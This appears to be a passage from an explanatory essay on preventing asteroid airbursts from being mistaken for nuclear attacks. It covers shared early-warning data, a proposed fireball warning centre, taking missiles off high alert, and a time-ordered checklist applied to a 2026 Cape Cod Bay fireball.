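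Sharing live warning data would cover more kinds of false alarm. In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that their countries would work together on early warning, and the United States offered to set up a joint centre in Moscow. American and Russian officers would sit in the same room, each side with displays from its own system, and could see each other's screens. The two countries tried a version of this over the New Year's weekend of 2000, when they feared that computers would mishandle the date. In June 2000, Clinton and President Putin signed an agreement to create a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center.

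The centre never began operating. In 2015 Barrett was still suggesting that the two countries reopen talks on a joint centre, and there is no public sign that one has opened since. If it had existed in 1983, American officers could have shown Soviet officers that American satellites had detected no launches. That would have helped only if the Soviet officers believed them, and a country planning a surprise attack would have every reason to send false data. Forden and colleagues reported in 2000 that some Russians also suspected the United States of wanting to study the weaknesses in Russia's system.

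A simpler option was to send filtered data from American satellites to Moscow over a dedicated line, at a cost of about $5 million over five years. This raised the same problem of trust, and sensors at the missile fields might be more convincing. Forden and colleagues suggested video monitors at both countries' fields, and Barrett suggested letting Russia put launch sensors on or near American silos. Neither could cover missiles on submarines. None of these arrangements would identify an asteroid unless the two sides also shared data on explosions.

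Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures as well. Each side would then know how the other treats an unexplained explosion, but would also learn which of the other's checks it might be able to exploit.

The nuclear-test-ban network offers evidence that does not depend on one government's word. Its infrasound readings would arrive too late to prevent a launch on warning, but they would be more useful after half a day, when a government that had not launched might face public pressure to retaliate.

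Matching the sound to a fireball can also be hard, because the US catalogue gives one location for each event, not its whole path. According to *The Role of Source Geometry and Atmospheric Propagation in Global Bolide Infrasound* (2026), this leaves unclear which part of the path produced a particular signal.

A warning before the asteroid arrives would be better still, because crews would expect a flash at a known time and place. Astronomers gave such a warning for the asteroid 2022 EB5, but they still miss most small ones. When NASA announced its data agreement with the Space Force in 2022, SpaceNews noted that the agency was deferring work on a mission it considered critical to tracking such objects.

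### Worden's warning centre

The United States often knows what caused an explosion long before other countries do. SpaceNews reported that American officials quickly identified the Mediterranean explosion of June 2002 as a meteor, but that releasing such data took weeks. If the meteor had exploded over Islamabad, the information that could have calmed Pakistan's leaders might have been in Colorado and not reached them.

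Worden proposed closing this gap by adding no more than ten people to US Space Command's existing warning centres. They would keep a catalogue of near-Earth objects and warn of impacts. When an explosion was natural, they would remove sensitive details from the data and quickly tell other countries.

Ten salaries cost little, so secrecy was the more serious obstacle. Fireball data can reveal how sensitive the American system for detecting nuclear explosions is. *Military Seeks Common Ground with Scientists on Fireball Data Flap* described a message in which Air Force Space Command called, for this reason, for a review of how the military protected fireball reports.

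No public source describes a centre like Worden's in 2026, but other organisations do parts of its work:

- **Predicting impacts.** NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) calculates where newly discovered asteroids will hit.
- **Publishing military data.** The Space Force reports fireballs to NASA, and CNEOS's *Fireballs* gives their time, place, height, speed and energy. The list includes only the brightest fireballs and is not meant to be complete.
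- **Detecting fireballs quickly.** The Space Dynamics Laboratory in Utah has built StarFall, software that searches data from the American lightning mappers in near real time, as SatNews (2025) reported. Its programme manager, quoted by spacearchive.info (2025), called rapid notification of natural impacts "vitally important".

These services leave gaps. *Simulated LSST Observations of Real Metre-scale Imminent Impactors* (2026) counts 372 fireballs from US government sensors over ten years, but only 220 had the velocity data that would help to rule out a missile warhead. StarFall's data come from satellites over the western hemisphere, which do not cover India or Pakistan. Coverage is incomplete even over American territory. Scamfer and colleagues report that both the government sensors and the lightning mappers missed the Alaskan fireball of April 2025.

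Civilian satellites can provide an independent check where they have coverage, as David (2026) notes in *Planetary Defense* about the South Atlantic fireball. In an earlier article by David, the asteroid expert Clark Chapman asked for regular military reports "hopefully very shortly after a detected event".

The first report would need only the time, the place and the word "natural" to prevent a war. The United States could send that within minutes and release the more revealing light curve later. India and Pakistan might trust the message because the United States would be a third party to their dispute. Russia would have less reason to trust it during a crisis with the United States.

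### Taking missiles off high alert

A state can also make a false alarm less dangerous by arranging its forces so that they cannot or will not launch quickly. It could change its plans to rule out launch on warning, or take missiles off high alert, for example by storing their warheads separately. If both superpowers had taken either step during the Cold War, the false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 could not have led straight to a retaliatory launch.

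The main objection is that an enemy might then destroy the missiles on the ground. Barrett cites Russian analysts who argue that launch on warning is the best way to guarantee deterrence, because Russia's forces might not survive a first strike. Some ways of easing that fear would also have a drawback for the United States. Official American guidance from 2013 called for keeping some ability to attack an opponent's forces, and taking missiles off alert could weaken that ability.

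Deterrence requires an enemy to expect retaliation, but the retaliation need not come within half an hour, because submarines at sea and mobile missiles can survive an attack and fire later. Podvig considers the Soviet decision not to rely on launch on warning perhaps the most important protection against false alarms. The argument for waiting is convincing for the United States and Russia, but weaker for a country with a small arsenal that an enemy might destroy in one attack.

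Another objection is that taking missiles off alert could lead to a race in a crisis. If one side began to reattach its warheads, the other might take this as preparation for an attack and hurry to do the same. Barrett's more limited option would reduce this danger by taking only some land-based missiles off alert, in a way the other side could verify. Submarines could remain ready throughout, so neither side would gain much by being first.

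Ruling out launch on warning does not stop an asteroid from triggering a counter-attack if a machine may still fire after the first explosion. Barrett notes that some Western analysts consider Dead Hand procedures less dangerous than launch on warning, but whether they are depends on how well the system's sensors can recognise an asteroid. Storing warheads separately protects against both false warnings and misidentified explosions, because no weapon is ready to launch.

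### A checklist for one airburst

The fireball of 30 May 2026 over Cape Cod Bay is a good case for testing a checklist because many instruments recorded it. It was also close to an American early-warning radar on Cape Cod, though there is no public record of what that radar detected. Nobody is known to have mistaken the fireball for an attack.

Suppose a crew had to decide whether the fireball was an attack. The table starts at 18:06:23 UTC, when it was brightest. The questions about missiles use typical detection times.

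| Time after the flash | Question | Answer for this fireball |
|---|---|---|
| First second | Did the light peak within a millisecond, with a strong radio pulse? | Military readings are not public; a fireball should produce neither |
| First few seconds | Was the source moving? | Yes; radar echoes trace it from 90 kilometres up to about 30 |
| 1–2 minutes | Had satellites seen a missile launch beforehand? | No launch is on public record |
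| 2 minutes | Are the places below it intact? | Yes; people reported a boom, not destruction |
| 5 minutes | When did the blast reach more distant towns? | At about 18:11, as expected from a distant explosion |
| 10 minutes | Have radars found incoming missiles? | None is on public record |
| 30 minutes | Have there been more explosions? | No |
| 1–2 hours | Does distant infrasound fit a fireball? | Yes; it supports a break-up high over the bay |

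Movement is the best early clue. *Radar and Infrasound Observations of the 2026 May 30 Cape Cod Bay* reports that the hot gas around the object reflected radio waves about as strongly as a large airliner reflects radar. A scientific meteor network near Boston took the measurements, and researchers worked out the object's path afterwards. A warning crew could use movement as a clue only if its own software calculated the path in seconds.

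Civilian satellites would probably have been slower. The lightning-mapper data arrive in 20-second files, which reached Smith and colleagues' computers within a minute, but a person then had to check any detection. In this case, the satellite's processing had registered the flash as lightning.

The check at two minutes needs only a telephone. The explosion was about 32 kilometres up, so its shock wave would have taken nearly two minutes to reach the ground directly below. A weapon exploding low over a town would have caused damage within seconds. If someone on the coast had seen the flash, stayed on the line and heard nothing for a minute, the crew would have known that the source was far away. *A Study of the 30 May 2026 Meteor Event* reports that hundreds of people heard the boom at about 18:11, nearly five minutes after the flash.

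The explosion's energy is not on the checklist because it would not have helped. US satellites measured 4.21 × 10¹¹ joules of light, or about 0.1 kilotons. CNEOS converts light into total energy with this formula, where E₀ is the energy of the light and both energies are in kilotons:

E = 8.25 × E₀^0.885 ≈ 1.1 kilotons

The formula is based on fireballs, so using it assumes the event was a fireball, which is what the crew has to determine. Infrasound measurements later gave an energy of 0.5 kilotons. A small nuclear weapon could release that much energy, or the amount the formula gave.

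If the crew cannot answer a question, it moves on to the next one and does not count the missing answer as evidence of an attack. For example, if the radio receiver had failed and no radar had followed the object, the telephone call could still have settled the matter within minutes. A machine programmed to fire after a flash and a loss of contact would have made none of these checks.

The checklist's delay would be a disadvantage if the explosion came from a nuclear weapon. An attacker might use a single warhead to blind the Cape Cod radar before a larger attack, and a crew that waited 30 minutes could lose the chance to launch land-based missiles. The satellites would still detect the missiles that followed, and American submarines at sea could still retaliate.
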